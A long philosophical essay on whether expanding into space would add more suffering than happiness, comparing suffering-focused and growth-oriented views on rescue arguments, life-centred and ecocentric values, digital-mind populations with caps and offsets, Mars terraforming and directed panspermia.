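Optimists who think a good life takes more than pleasure face another problem. If a good life needs friendship, achievement and freedom together, most futures will lack something important, while pain alone is enough to make a future bad. The philosopher Thomas Hurka compares a world of only mindless pleasure, which does not seem very good, with a world of only pain, which seems terrible. This asymmetry weakens the inference that the future will be good because people will aim at good things. The expected value of the future could still be positive, since the few excellent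 futures might be good enough to make up for the rest.

Even Brauner and Grosse-Holz put fairly little weight on the optimistic hope that wiser successors would stop expanding if it was going badly. Successors good enough to stop for moral reasons would probably have settled space quite kindly anyway, and the ones who would do the most harm would not stop.

### Expansion as rescue

Brauner puts more weight on what might happen if humans stay at home or die out. Another species or a misaligned AI might settle the region instead, as in Tomasik's calculation. The universe may already contain beings who suffer, and only a civilisation that spreads could help them. Brauner calls their continued suffering an "S-risk by omission", where an S-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering, argues that only humans or their successors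 could phase out the cruelties of nature on Earth and perhaps look after the rest of the observable universe.

This argument gives no weight to happiness, so even a strong negative utilitarian could accept it. It depends on how much suffering exists elsewhere in the universe and what the rescuers would do when they arrived. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that expansion would relieve twice as much suffering as it created. They describe their inputs as wild guesses and the result as an upper bound, because the universe might contain less suffering than the rescuers could relieve.

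The estimate assumes successors would devote 40 times as many resources to aims that agree with our considered values as to aims that directly oppose them. Suffering-focused critics think even 10 to 1 would be optimistic, because people who want to help alien life may also want there to be more of it. If the ratio were 10 to 1 and everything else stayed the same, expansion would create twice as much suffering as it relieved. The rescue argument gives suffering-focused people a reason to be less hostile to expansion, but I wouldn't call it a case for expansion, because changing one guess by a factor of four reverses its conclusion.

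Some of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's other reasons for preventing human extinction don't support expansion into space. For instance, they argue that work to prevent extinction also makes wars and global catastrophes less likely. Someone could accept that and still want humanity to stay on Earth.

### War, distance and failed terraforming

Gottlieb asks whether humans should settle space. In his framework, a person compares the ratio of good to bad that they expect in the future with their exchange rate, which is the lowest ratio they would accept. To find the exchange rate, he uses a thought experiment from David Althaus, who writes about population ethics. The person imagines a world where 100 people suffer extremely and everyone else lives in a utopia with no involuntary suffering, then decides how many people must live in the utopia for the world to be worth creating. Someone who says ten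 billion would only just accept the proportions in Vinding's population.

He then goes through arguments that settlement would cause suffering on a vast scale. The political scientist Daniel Deudney warns of new kinds of war, totalitarian rule in space colonies, and branches of humanity so different that they become aliens to each other. Gottlieb grants that this may be a real problem, and distance makes it worse. Drawing on past empires, Kevin Kohler estimates that a government can reach about as far as a message can travel in three months, but even at the speed of light, a message would take 4.2 years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun.

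Gottlieb usually replies by asking how much worse things would be than if everyone stayed on Earth. For example, people could turn asteroid-deflection technology into a weapon, but bases across the solar system would also make it easier to deflect asteroids that threaten Earth by chance. He also expects settlement to encourage cultured meat, since raising livestock in a space colony would be impractical.

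Another critic, Kovic, imagines that terraforming Venus fails and leaves two billion people there with chronic breathing problems, while half a million people on Mars are even sicker. Gottlieb answers that if their lives are still worth living, this outcome is better than never settling either planet under most reasonable moral theories. The total view implies this, but someone who accepts neutrality, even in Rabinowicz's form, need not agree.

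He also defines a suffering catastrophe narrowly. Lives must be vastly worse on the whole than they would otherwise have been, so an increase in suffering that comes only from having more people does not count. By that standard, Vinding's population is not a catastrophe, because nearly everyone in it is extremely happy. A suffering-focused reader can fairly object that the definition excludes the case they are most worried about.

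In his conclusion, Gottlieb avoids saying explicitly whether we morally should colonise space. If pressed, he would say that we should, but he is not especially confident, because the answer depends on moral and empirical assumptions that may be wrong.

### What would change their minds

For a total utilitarian, the relevant evidence concerns the balance of happiness and suffering. Brauner says his argument about successors' preferences depends mostly on whether those preferences will agree with ours, so signs that humans were likely to lose control of the future would count against it. So would a discovery that digital workers work much better when they suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest comparing how much people spend on helping others with how much they spend on harming them. Their optimism would be more plausible if people ended factory farming once cheap substitutes existed, and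 less plausible if they kept it anyway.

Someone who thinks no happiness can make up for agony would learn little from better average welfare. They would want to know how much extreme suffering expansion would add in total, whether there are many beings to rescue, and who would settle the region if humans did not.

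## Growth for the sake of life, knowledge or diversity: does it need sentient beings?

Some people value life, knowledge or diversity for its own sake, and would want life to spread through space even if Brauner and Grosse-Holz turned out to be wrong about the balance of happiness and suffering. To see whether these people disagree with suffering-focused people, suppose that every sentient being disappeared and everything else stayed. If very little of what they value would be gone, the two sides may not have much to argue about, since nothing can suffer in a world without sentient beings.

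People don't always separate valuing life from valuing sentient life. In *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, Sivula adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Routley. The last person alive knows that all other life will die out painlessly after her. She could save fragments of it with a fair amount of effort, but she doesn't bother. Sivula expects most people to think she acts wrongly, although there is no human left for her to harm. That is some evidence that people value life apart from its use to humans, but we can't tell from it whether they have in mind non-sentient life, such as moss, or sentient animals, such as deer.

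### Life by the kilogram

Mautner, in *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space* (2009), bases his ethics on chemistry. In every cell, genes code for proteins, and the proteins help to copy the genes. What he calls biotic ethics values this cycle itself, and panbiotic ethics adds the aim of having as much of it as possible in every habitat life can reach. Mautner, a chemist, measures the amount of life as

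BIOTA = ∫ *B*(*t*) d*t*,

where *B*(*t*) is the total mass of living matter at time *t*. The unit is the kilogram-year. He estimates that the carbon-rich asteroids could support 6 × 10²⁰ kg of living matter, which would come to 3 × 10³⁰ kilogram-years over the five billion years the Sun has left.

By this measure, a tonne of bacteria is worth as much as a tonne of elephants that lives equally long. If all the animals vanished, the only loss would be their weight, which microbes could replace.

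Mautner's argument for these values doesn't favour animals either. Organisms behave as if they were trying to survive and reproduce, so he infers that the purpose of life is to live, and that humans share this purpose because they are alive. Tomasik (2014) objects that "the purpose of life" can mean what living things tend to bring about or what a person has reason to aim at, and that Mautner moves from the first meaning to the second. The objection seems to me only partly right, because Mautner also appeals to a feeling of kinship with other organisms. But bacteria are also our kin, so this appeal doesn't favour animals.

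Mautner does want some sentient beings. He says that "we may wish to maximize conscious life", and in *Astroecology and the future of life* (Mautner 2014) he would also send simple multicellular organisms to "jump-start higher evolution". He hopes that some of their descendants will become civilisations that spread life further. Sentient beings are useful to him because bacteria can't build spacecraft. He wants biological brains to stay in control because he doubts that robots would have a stake in preserving biological life. So if all sentient beings vanished tomorrow, the life he values would survive on Earth, but it would have little chance of outlasting the Sun.

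### Whole ecosystems

In *Greening the Universe*, Owe (2022) holds that microbes alone are not enough. She is an ecocentrist, who places the highest value on the whole system of living things and their surroundings, including its history and what it may become. She thinks ensuring life exists somewhere in space "might be good", but helping life and civilisation to flourish there is "much better". To do this, people could terraform planets or build Earth-like habitats from scratch.

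Without sentient beings, such a habitat might keep its plants, fungi and microbes. It would lose subjective experience and love, which Owe lists among the values in the story of life on Earth, and many of the relationships between species that she cares about. She also strongly suspects that much of nature, perhaps all of it, is sentient. If trees can feel, a habitat without sentient beings could not have a forest either. Suffering-focused people who shared her suspicion would have to worry that trees might suffer too.

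But she names minimising the suffering as one of the challenges in reproducing Earth, although she also warns against judging other organisms' wellbeing by human experience.

### One of each

In *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, Baum and Owe (2024) quote Thomas Aquinas's remark that although an angel is better than a stone, two angels are not therefore better than an angel and a stone. They start from a definition in which a collection is more diverse if it has more kinds of thing, if the kinds are more evenly represented, or if the kinds differ more from each other.

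Baum and Owe test whether diversity is good in itself by adapting a test from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who asked whether a thing would still be good if it existed alone. In their version, the universe is about to end, and humanity can put three objects in a capsule that will survive, though nobody will ever see them. The objects come in three unknown kinds, and Baum and Owe would choose one of each over three of the same. They would still hope for one of each if the objects were picked at random.

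This suggests that some people value diversity even when it benefits nobody. But the preference may be weak, since the capsule case leaves out everything that might compete with it, and Baum and Owe themselves think diversity may matter less than other values.

A world of plants and microbes could be very diverse, but it would lack part of the value because it would have no animals and no minds. Restoring that value wouldn't take a galaxy full of animals. On this view the second object of a kind adds less than the first, which favours a few animals of many kinds over billions of the same kind. The animals also needn't suffer in many different ways. When Baum and Owe imagine that the capsule must carry three people in excruciating pain, they tentatively think it would be better if all three had the same kind of pain.

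### Complexity and knowledge

If every animal died out, life would lose mainly brains and keep most of the complexity that Mautner admires in it, since even the simplest cell has thousands of finely tuned molecules working together.

Knowledge is harder to classify because people disagree about whether it requires sentience. Someone who thinks an unfeeling machine could know things might accept a universe of such machines, while someone who values the experience of understanding would regard almost everything as lost, even if the libraries remained. But the second view requires only that the scientists be sentient, and they can be happy. Research on sentient beings is more difficult because its subjects may suffer, as with the simulated wild animals that worry Tomasik. A biologist who wanted to know what being hunted is like for a deer might need a deer that can feel it.

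### Why robot wolves won't do

Dennett preferred the real predators in his woods to "robot beasties". The environmental philosopher Ned Hettinger holds that respecting nature includes respecting its painful trade-offs, in which some animals live by killing others. Both value something that would be lost without sentient beings.

Turning carnivores into herbivores would not satisfy Hettinger either, because it would end the relationship between hunter and prey that he values. Bruers, Davis and colleagues propose doing this with biotechnology in *Nature without suffering*, and they consider it the way of ending predation most likely to preserve biodiversity. It might therefore satisfy someone who wants many species.

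Someone might value an evolved wolf more than a robot that looks and moves the same because of the wolf's history. Baum and Owe discuss the example of Napoleon's hat, which people value because it was his, so a similar hat he never wore would not replace it. An evolved wolf likewise has a history that a robot lacks, in which its ancestors and those of the deer shaped each other. Another possible reason is that the wolf belongs to a larger whole. Owe thinks living things depend on each other so closely that it is hard to locate the value in any one of them. If so, removing the wolves and deer from a forest could also reduce the value of what remains.

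These answers give better reasons to keep Earth's wolves than to create new ones elsewhere. The philosopher Robert Elliot doubted that environmental engineering could restore nature's value, and Sivula notes that the same doubt may apply to planets that humans seed. Sivula replies that it would be surprising if we valued Earth's wildlife any less after discovering that aliens had seeded the planet. That seems right for a planet where animals have evolved over billions of years, but it gives less reason to value a Martian park recently stocked with wolves.

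Popular attitudes to species also mostly concern preservation. Livermore's *Valuing Diversity* (2024) notes that many people think there are reasons not to cause extinctions beyond the species' usefulness to us. In *The Meat Eaters* (National Humanities Center, 2010), the philosopher Jeff McMahan quotes Ronald Dworkin, who thought that people treat existing species as sacred but see no need to engineer new ones. Dworkin wrote that few people believe the world would be worse if there had always been fewer species of birds.

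McMahan doubts that species have this kind of value. Biologists have no agreed way to draw the boundaries between them, and he sees no reason why donkeys as a group should have a special value that mules lack. He concludes that we have reason to want all carnivorous species to die out, provided this would not cause more harm than it prevented. His argument is a problem for people who treat each species as sacred, but Hettinger can accept that the boundaries between species are blurry and still value predation.

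### If suffering exceeds happiness

Sivula sketches a reply to the worry about suffering but doesn't defend it. The reply is that a galaxy with life might be better than an empty one simply because it has life, even if it contains more suffering than happiness. Sivula thinks this would persuade people worried about suffering only if they also valued the existence of life very highly for its own sake.

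Suppose that we can add such values together. Let *L*ₐ be the value of life's existence in a galaxy with animals, and let *W* be the balance of happiness over suffering there. The living galaxy is better than an empty one if *L*ₐ + *W* is above zero, so a high enough *L*ₐ can make up for a negative *W*. But the galaxy could also contain only microbes. They have no welfare, so the value of that galaxy is just *L*ₘ, the value of life's existence without animals. The galaxy with animals is better only if

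*L*ₐ − *L*ₘ > −*W*.

If there is more suffering than happiness, the right-hand side is positive, so the *extra* value of having animals, beyond the value of life itself, must exceed the excess of suffering. On Mautner's measure, the extra value is zero if the two galaxies contain the same mass of living matter for the same time. For someone like Hettinger, it could be large.

The comparison assumes that the microbes stay microbes, but over billions of years they might evolve into animals. Mautner would be pleased by that, while suffering-focused people would want a way to prevent it.

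### Good for whom?

*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, an unsigned draft paper, also objects that the existence of life or of a rich ecosystem, even if it is good in some sense, isn't good *for* the animal that starves there. The paper calls it presumptuous and uncompassionate to decide on an animal's behalf that it ought to live for the sake of something unrelated to how its life feels. The animals may suffer for a good that nobody experiences, whereas in Scanlon's case of the trapped technician, the viewers at least enjoy the football.

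In *Toward a consensus on the intrinsic value of biodiversity*, Morrow (2024) argues that biodiversity plausibly has intrinsic value in a weak sense, but probably not in the stronger sense connected with moral standing. A starving animal plausibly does have moral standing. If so, its suffering and the loss of some diversity are not competing claims by two victims.

A committed non-welfarist can concede all of this. Hettinger can hold that a world with predation is better or more worthy of respect without claiming that predation is good for the deer. The objection defeats the draft's main target, the claim that creating wild animals is a kindness to them, but it doesn't prove that everything good must be good for somebody.

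It is more persuasive to people who are unsure. The draft quotes a later paper in which Sivula warns against risking suffering on a huge scale, which is certainly bad, for something only plausibly good. Many people doubt that an ecosystem has value apart from anyone's welfare, while hardly anyone disputes that suffering is bad. Someone who gives the idea that ecosystems have such value a one-in-three chance has a reason to start with microbes.

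### Where the conflict is real

| What people value | How much is lost without sentient beings |
|---|---|
| Gene and protein life (Mautner) | None of the core value, if other organisms replace the animals' mass |
| Flourishing ecosystems (Owe) | Much of it, or all of it if sentience pervades nature |
| Diversity (Baum and Owe) | Part of it |
| Complexity | Brains, but not the complexity of cells |
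| Knowledge | Little if unfeeling machines can know things, otherwise nearly all |
| Real predators (Hettinger, Dennett) | All of it |

Excluding sentient beings could be a large loss to people who value knowledge or diversity, but that does not always mean a real conflict with suffering-focused views, because neither value requires suffering. Someone who values knowledge may need sentient scientists but does not need them to be miserable, and someone who values diversity could welcome many kinds of contented mind. Suffering-focused people might still object to the risks of creating these beings.

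Mautner disagrees with suffering reducers less than his measure of life in kilogram-years suggests. He thinks any danger to all life is an infinite risk, so he would refuse a deal that confined life to Earth. But he also says that seeding a few hundred solar systems would secure life while leaving hundreds of billions of stars untouched. If life on the seeded planets could stay microbial, he would get the security he wants and suffering reducers would have little reason to object. He would have to give up his hope that intelligent beings will evolve there, a real loss to him, though settlers could still carry intelligent life elsewhere.

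The conflict with Owe's view depends on how much predation, disease and early death a flourishing ecosystem requires. She would welcome less suffering but would not accept a few kinds of plant as a substitute for a living world.

The conflict is hardest to avoid with people who want to create new worlds where animals hunt and are hunted. Dennett's remark about his woods doesn't show that he wants this, and Hettinger could respect existing predation without wanting to start more. People who do want to start more cannot accept microbes or painless animals as a substitute, because the prey's fear and pain are part of what they want to create.

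## Vast digital populations: does a tiny share of suffering matter if the total is huge?

A vast population of happy digital minds does not have to include any suffering, unlike a new world where wolves hunt deer, and most builders would regard a suffering mind as a mistake. But in a very large population, even rare mistakes add up to a huge number of suffering minds. The two sides disagree about how to judge such a population when almost everyone else in it is happy.

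### How minds built to be happy could suffer

Software can be copied exactly, so any fault in a digital mind would be copied too. Suppose that 10²⁰ minds run on a billion different designs, with 10¹¹ copies of each. If testers overlook one design whose distress never switches off, 10¹¹ minds will suffer. There may be little time to correct the mistake. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin repeat a point by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that a digital mind could live through many lifetimes of experience in a few hours, because electronic circuits are so much faster than neurons.

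A design that works well at first can also change. Some respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey expected digital minds to do well partly because they could modify themselves, but a mind that modifies itself may become something nobody has tested. If slightly anxious digital workers get more done, and their owners keep copying the most productive ones, anxiety will spread through the population without anyone intending it. The owners' values may change too, and a later generation may stop paying for the safeguards.

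Builders may also fail to notice that something can feel, as with Tomasik's suffering subroutines. The survey's respondents disagreed about whether people would create digital minds deliberately or as a by-product of other work. They expected a minority of digital minds to wrongly deny having any experiences, and Caviola and Saad point out that a small percentage of a huge population is still a large number. Some respondents also worried about intense suffering during training, which a count of finished minds would leave out.

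Some owners will break whatever rules there are. Minimum welfare standards would do more to restrain careless owners than cruel ones. Respondents gave neglect and mistreatment as reasons to expect bad lives, though overall they leaned slightly towards expecting good ones.

### One in a billion

Nobody knows how often builders would create digital minds whose lives are not worth living, so any error rate is an assumption. A rate of one in a billion is generous to the builders. At that rate, only about eight people on Earth today would have lives not worth living.

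Let *N* be the number of minds and *s* the share of them that suffer. Count each happy life as 1 and each suffering life as −*k*. The total value is

*N*[(1 − *s*) − *ks*],

which is positive whenever *s* is below 1/(1 + *k*).

If a population has *N* = 10²⁰ minds and a share *s* = 10⁻⁹ of them suffer, then 10¹¹ minds suffer, roughly as many as all the humans ever born. If it takes a million happy lives to make up for one suffering life (*k* = 1,000,000), the suffering counts for 10¹⁷ against almost 10²⁰ for the happiness, or about 0.1%. A total utilitarian would approve of this population unless *k* were about a billion or more.

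Many growth-oriented people would choose a much lower *k*. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, allows for uncertainty about which moral view is right and estimates that bads such as suffering should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods such as happiness. *k* also depends on how intense the suffering is. If agony is a thousand times as intense as the happiness of an ordinary good life, a weight of 10 gives *k* = 10,000, and the harm is 1/100,000 of the good.

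*Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, a suffering-focused response to an earlier book of his, objects that the book never addresses whether any good can outweigh extreme suffering. For someone who thinks no good can, no finite *k* is high enough, so this population is worse than no population.

The two sides also disagree about population growth. For a total utilitarian, *N* doesn't affect whether the total is positive, so if it is, a larger population with the same *s* makes the outcome better. Someone who counts only suffering values the outcome at −*ksN*, so growth makes it worse.

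Better safeguards don't necessarily bring them together. Suppose that engineers cut the error rate a thousandfold while the population grows a millionfold.

| | Minds | Share suffering | Minds suffering | Net value if *k* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10²⁰ | 10⁻⁹ | 10¹¹ | about 10²⁰ |
| Safer, same size | 10²⁰ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁸ | about 10²⁰ |
| Safer and larger | 10²⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 10¹⁴ | about 10²⁶ |

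Between the first and last rows of the table, the number of victims grows a thousandfold even though each mind's risk of suffering falls a thousandfold. The number of victims falls only if the risk shrinks faster than the population grows. Total utilitarians also have less and less reason, by their own view, to pay for further improvements, because removing all the suffering would be worth 0.1% of the population's value in the first row but only a millionth of it in the last.

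### Is the share the right measure?

One argument for judging by the share of suffering is that each mind that might be created would have only a one-in-a-billion chance of a terrible life and would be nearly certain to have a happy one. People accept greater risks of a terrible injury whenever they drive to the shops. But drivers choose that risk, and nobody can ask a mind for its consent before it exists. The builders also know almost exactly how many minds will have terrible lives.

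The share of minds that suffer is some evidence of how careful their builders were. A company with 10¹¹ suffering minds among 10²⁰ has taken far more care than one with 10¹⁰ among 10¹², although it has ten times as many victims. That matters when people decide whom to blame or whose methods to copy, but it doesn't follow that the first company's victims matter less.

The average view gives a more systematic reason to ignore the total. Average welfare is 1 − *s*(1 + *k*), which does not depend on *N*. With *k* at a million, the average rises from 0.999 in the first row of the table to 0.999999 in the last. On this view, the safeguards are a small improvement, and the growth is neither good nor bad.

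Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives a case that makes it hard to rely on averages when judging suffering. In Hell One, ten innocent people suffer great agony for fifty years. In Hell Two, ten million innocent people suffer equally great agony for fifty years minus a day. Average suffering is slightly higher in Hell One, so on the average view it is worse, even though Hell Two contains nearly a million times as much suffering.

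Someone could avoid counting the total by saying that extra suffering matters less and less once there is enough of it. Parfit finds this very implausible, because another person's agony is just as bad however many others are already in agony. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, gives another reason to reject a limit on how bad suffering can be. In a world already close to the limit, a small amount of extra good would justify adding any amount of suffering. Chappell (2025), in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, argues that separate people have independent value, so torturing five people to death is five times as bad as torturing one to death.

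These are good reasons to count every victim in full, but a total utilitarian already does that. Parfit says that other people's happiness cannot reduce the badness of suffering in a life not worth living. A total utilitarian can agree and still think that the happiness outweighs the suffering. Total utilitarians and suffering reducers both count totals, but they disagree about whether happiness can outweigh such suffering.

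### If happiness levels off

Many people hold a third view, that the first trillion happy lives matter a great deal and the next trillion similar lives matter less. Parfit illustrates how value that diminishes this way can have a limit with the series 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which never adds up to more than 2. But most of these people would not say that agony matters less as more minds suffer it.

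With this combination, the size of the population can determine whether the result is good or bad. Suppose that happiness can never be worth more than 10¹⁵, measured in happy lives, and keep *k* at a million and *s* at one in a billion. In a population of 10¹⁶, the happiness could be worth nearly 10¹⁵ and the suffering counts for 10¹³, so the result is very good. In a population of 10²⁰, where lives are just as good on average and the same share of them is terrible, the suffering counts for 10¹⁷, a hundred times the most that happiness can be worth.

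Beard and Kaczmarek call this kind of result "Another Absurd Conclusion" in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*. Parfit reached the original Absurd Conclusion by supposing that the limit on happiness applied separately to each century. The same lives would then be very good if spread over many centuries but very bad if all lived in one, so he gave up the limit. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), giving up the limit becomes the Simple View, on which every life worth living adds some good, and that good never diminishes. Beard and Kaczmarek note that the Simple View makes the repugnant conclusion harder to avoid. In *What's really wrong with the limited quantity view?* (2001), Mulgan thinks Parfit's argument against the limit fails, although he has his own objection to the limit.

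Parfit's version does seem absurd, since it is hard to see why the date of a life should matter so much. The version about size is easier to accept. A person who values knowledge or diversity may think a second galaxy of similar minds adds little to the first, but that each mind that suffers there is a new victim.

People who put a limit on the value of happiness also have to decide when to apply it. Forethought distinguishes two methods. Separate aggregation applies the limit to the goods, calculates the badness of the bads separately, and adds the results. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods, then applies the limit to what is left.

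The essay compares a world containing 10 units of good and 1 of bad with a world containing 5 units of good and none of bad. As an illustration, suppose *x* units of good are worth *x*/(1 + *x*), which never reaches 1, and *x* units of bad are worth the negative of that. Separate aggregation gives the mixed world 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41, and the pure world 5/6, or about 0.83. Joint aggregation subtracts the bad from the good first, leaving 9 units, so the mixed world gets 9/10 and ranks above the pure world.

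The difference becomes extreme over astronomical distances. Suppose that an excellent society confined to our solar system would already be at least halfway to the limit on value, that goods and bads count equally, and that a civilisation fills all 10²² stars it can reach. If it devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to something bad, it produces a whole star system's worth of bads. On separate aggregation, the future then achieves less than half of what it could have. The same fraction of the world's present wealth, which is about $400 trillion, is a few millionths of a cent.

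A small share of suffering matters far less under joint aggregation. In the population of 10²⁰, 99.9% of the good remains after subtracting the suffering, which is far more than enough to reach the limit. But joint aggregation is harder to defend when happiness and suffering nearly balance. If a population of 10²⁰ has so much misery that its total value is exactly zero, and the limit is still 10¹⁵, adding 10¹⁶ happy lives, one for every ten thousand existing minds, could take the whole from worthless to almost as good as possible. Forethought finds it strange that such a small change could matter so much, and considers separate aggregation with no limit on badness perhaps the least implausible version of a limited view.

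That verdict helps opponents of vast digital populations more than the essay's general subject would suggest. Someone who is not suffering-focused can still reject the population of 10²⁰ if they count happiness and agony separately and think that the value of happiness levels off while the badness of agony does not.

### A cap on total suffering

A cap would limit the number of suffering lives that creators may cause, so that *sN* ≤ *C*, where *s* is the share of minds that suffer and *N* is the number created. With *C* at 10¹¹, they could create 10²⁰ minds if one in a billion suffers, or 10²³ if one in a trillion does. Creators who want to exceed those totals would first have to reduce the share that suffer. The cap should cover all time, because a cap for each century would allow the same amount of suffering again every century.

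Both sides also have to agree on which suffering to count. Parfit calls suffering compensated if it comes within a life that is worth living, and suggests that extra lives of this kind don't make the outcome worse. But a suffering reducer who doubts that later joy can make up for agony, even within one life, would want to count compensated suffering too. If every happy mind in the population of 10²⁰ spends one hour in agony, the total is about 10¹⁶ years. If the 10¹¹ suffering minds each live for a century in constant agony, their total is 10¹³ years, about a thousandth as much.

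How high the cap should be is a harder question. Suppose that without a deal, there is an even chance that nobody builds anything and an even chance that the growth side builds 10²⁶ minds with an error rate of one in a billion. The expected result is 5 × 10²⁵ minds, 5 × 10¹⁶ of them suffering. If the growth side would adopt better safeguards, with an error rate of one in a trillion, only as part of a deal, then a deal could allow all 10²⁶ minds with 10¹⁴ suffering, and both sides would prefer it to no deal. A cap as low as 5 × 10¹³ suffering minds would still give total utilitarians as many minds as they expected without a deal. A cap of 10¹¹ would give them only 10²³ minds, five hundred times fewer, so they would refuse.

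In this example, all the gains from trade come from the safeguards. Once both sides have agreed on those, the growth side must give up about a trillion happy lives to spare one more mind from suffering, and neither side has anything left to offer on this issue alone. If the growth side would have adopted the safeguards anyway, fighting would result in an expected 5 × 10¹³ suffering minds. That number is then the only cap neither side would refuse, and neither gains from it. At this point the dispute is irreducible, at least between people who count only suffering and people whose values are linear in resources. Someone who thinks happiness levels off at 10¹⁵ would readily accept the much lower cap of 10¹¹.

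### A size limit that builders have to earn

A cap is useless if the builders are wrong about the error rate. A size limit could put the burden of proof on them by letting the population grow only to a size that tests have shown to be safe.

If testers examine *n* minds and each has an independent chance *s* of suffering, the probability of finding no suffering is (1 − *s*)ⁿ, which is about *e*^(−*sn*). This falls to 5% when *sn* is about 3. So if testers find no suffering in *n* minds, they can be 95% confident that *s* is below 3/*n*. To show that *s* is below one in a billion, they would need to test three billion minds and find no suffering, and for one in a trillion they would need to test three trillion.

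Suppose a rule limits the population so that no more than 300 minds would be expected to suffer at the highest error rate the tests haven't ruled out. Each round of tests that finds no suffering then allows a population a hundred times larger than the number tested. Starting with a trial of a thousand minds, nine such rounds would allow a population of more than 10²⁰. But if the true error rate is one in a billion, testers would start to find suffering minds after examining a few billion, and the population would have to stop at around 300 billion until someone fixed the cause.

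This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but copies of one design share its errors, so testing three billion copies is closer to testing the design once. A one-in-a-billion chance that a shared fault makes all 10²⁰ minds suffer has the same expected toll as 10¹¹ separate failures, but the shared fault will almost certainly not show up in the tests. A separate limit on the number of copies of each design would help by capping the damage from any one overlooked fault.

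The tests also have to detect suffering. If they miss half of the suffering minds at random, testers can compensate by doubling the sample. But if the tests rely on what minds report, and one kind of mind always denies having feelings, no sample is large enough to reveal that kind's suffering. Welfare science has yet to settle whether anyone can tell if a digital mind feels anything. Until it does, a strict size limit would amount to a ban on large populations. Suffering reducers would gladly accept that, while the growth side would want to know how long the ban would last.

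### Offsets

An offset would require creators to prevent more suffering than they cause. If 10¹¹ of the minds they create suffer and the rule is two for one, they must prevent 2 × 10¹¹ comparable lives of suffering. They could do this by, for instance, improving the lives of animals or paying other builders to adopt safer designs. The world would then contain 10¹¹ fewer terrible lives than if the creators had done nothing. Even someone who counts only suffering should prefer that to no population and no offset, so this is the most generous of the proposed terms to them.

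A strict suffering reducer can still object that the creators should prevent the 2 × 10¹¹ lives of suffering and build nothing. Compared with that, building the population adds 10¹¹ victims. This is a good reason to deny that the offset justifies the population, but a poor one for refusing the deal if the creators would otherwise help nobody. Suffering reducers would need to trust that the creators wouldn't have helped without the deal, just as Ord's vegetarian had to trust that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway.

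Others would object even if building nothing were not an option. Someone who, like Mayerfeld, combines a duty to reduce suffering with respect for persons may think that creating a being for a life of agony wrongs that being, whatever the creator does for others. Paying for two ambulances does not excuse a driver who knowingly runs someone over. Vinding finds that torture could be permissible when it spares someone else worse torture, but his case differs from an offset because the victim's suffering is what spares the other person. The suffering of the digital minds spares nobody, since it is the payment that helps others, and the creators could make that payment without creating those minds.

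Another objection follows from Mogensen's first premise, that enough tortured lives are worse than any number of lives only just not worth living. Anyone who accepts this premise will think that creators could make up for billions of lives of agony only by preventing other agony, not by preventing mild discontent, however much of it they prevented.

There may not be enough suffering of that kind for the creators to prevent. If the population in the table grows to 10²⁶, 10¹⁴ of its minds suffer, so the creators must prevent 2 × 10¹⁴ terrible lives, more than ten thousand for every person now alive. Earth has enough insects to reach that number, if insects can suffer and if sparing one counts for as much as sparing a digital mind. Otherwise the creators would have to prevent suffering elsewhere in the universe, and nobody knows whether there is any.

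## Spreading wild ecosystems to other worlds

Nobody knows of any suffering beyond Earth, but two kinds of project could create it. Terraforming would make a nearby planet habitable, most likely Mars, and people would probably live there as it changed. Directed panspermia would send microbes to planets around other stars and leave them to evolve. Both could eventually lead to wild animals, but only the terraformed planet would have people there to look after them.

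### Mars

The average temperature on Mars is about −70 °C, and most of its surface is too cold and its air too thin for liquid water. DeBenedictis, Kite and colleagues (2025), in *The case for Mars terraforming research*, want scientists to find out whether people could change this, before a wider public debate about whether they should. They divide the work into three phases:

1. Engineers warm the planet by about 30 °C, enough to start melting the ice. They could reflect extra sunlight onto it with solar sails, cover areas of ground with heat-trapping tiles, or release engineered particles into the air.
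2. Microbes that need no oxygen and can tolerate cold, salt and radiation grow in the warmest, wettest places. Other organisms follow, and photosynthesis begins to produce oxygen.
3. Complex plants and perhaps trees spread, "but not necessarily animal life".

DeBenedictis and colleagues think the warming could happen well within a century. But photosynthesis alone would take millennia to give the whole planet enough oxygen for people to breathe, though large domes could have it within a year or two. Other scientists doubt that terraforming is achievable at all.

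Animals would therefore come late, and only if settlers decided to bring them. In *An Introduction to Mars Terraforming 2025 Workshop Summary*, Stork and DeBenedictis work back from possible final states of the planet to the steps needed to reach them. Before anyone warmed the ice, people planning this way could choose between a Mars with forests and a Mars with predators. DeBenedictis and colleagues also insist that any method of warming be reversible within years. Removing microbes from the soil might be much harder than reversing the warming, although microbes don't suffer.

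### Other stars

*Developing Ecospheres on Transiently Habitable Planets* (Gros 2016) proposes the Genesis project, which would use probes to bring bacteria and more complex single-celled organisms to other planets. Life on Earth began at least 3.5 billion years ago, but most kinds of animal appeared only about 540 million years ago, in the Cambrian explosion. Gros thinks that many planets don't stay habitable long enough for life to develop that far on its own. Bringing these organisms could give such planets a head start of three to four billion years.

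Powerful lasers would accelerate a light robotic probe, and a magnetic or electric sail would slow it down as it approached its destination. Reaching a planet within 100 light years would take at least 1,000 to 10,000 years. The probe would inspect the planet from orbit and release microbes, made in an onboard gene laboratory, only if it detected no higher forms of life. According to *The Genesis project* (2016), a news report on Phys.org, the planet would then need tens of millions to a hundred million years to develop.

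The probe would decide for itself whether to start. Gros rejects having it wait for instructions from Earth, because that would depend on people keeping a commitment for many generations, and human history gives little reason to expect that. He finds it appealing that the craft could be "launch-and-forget."

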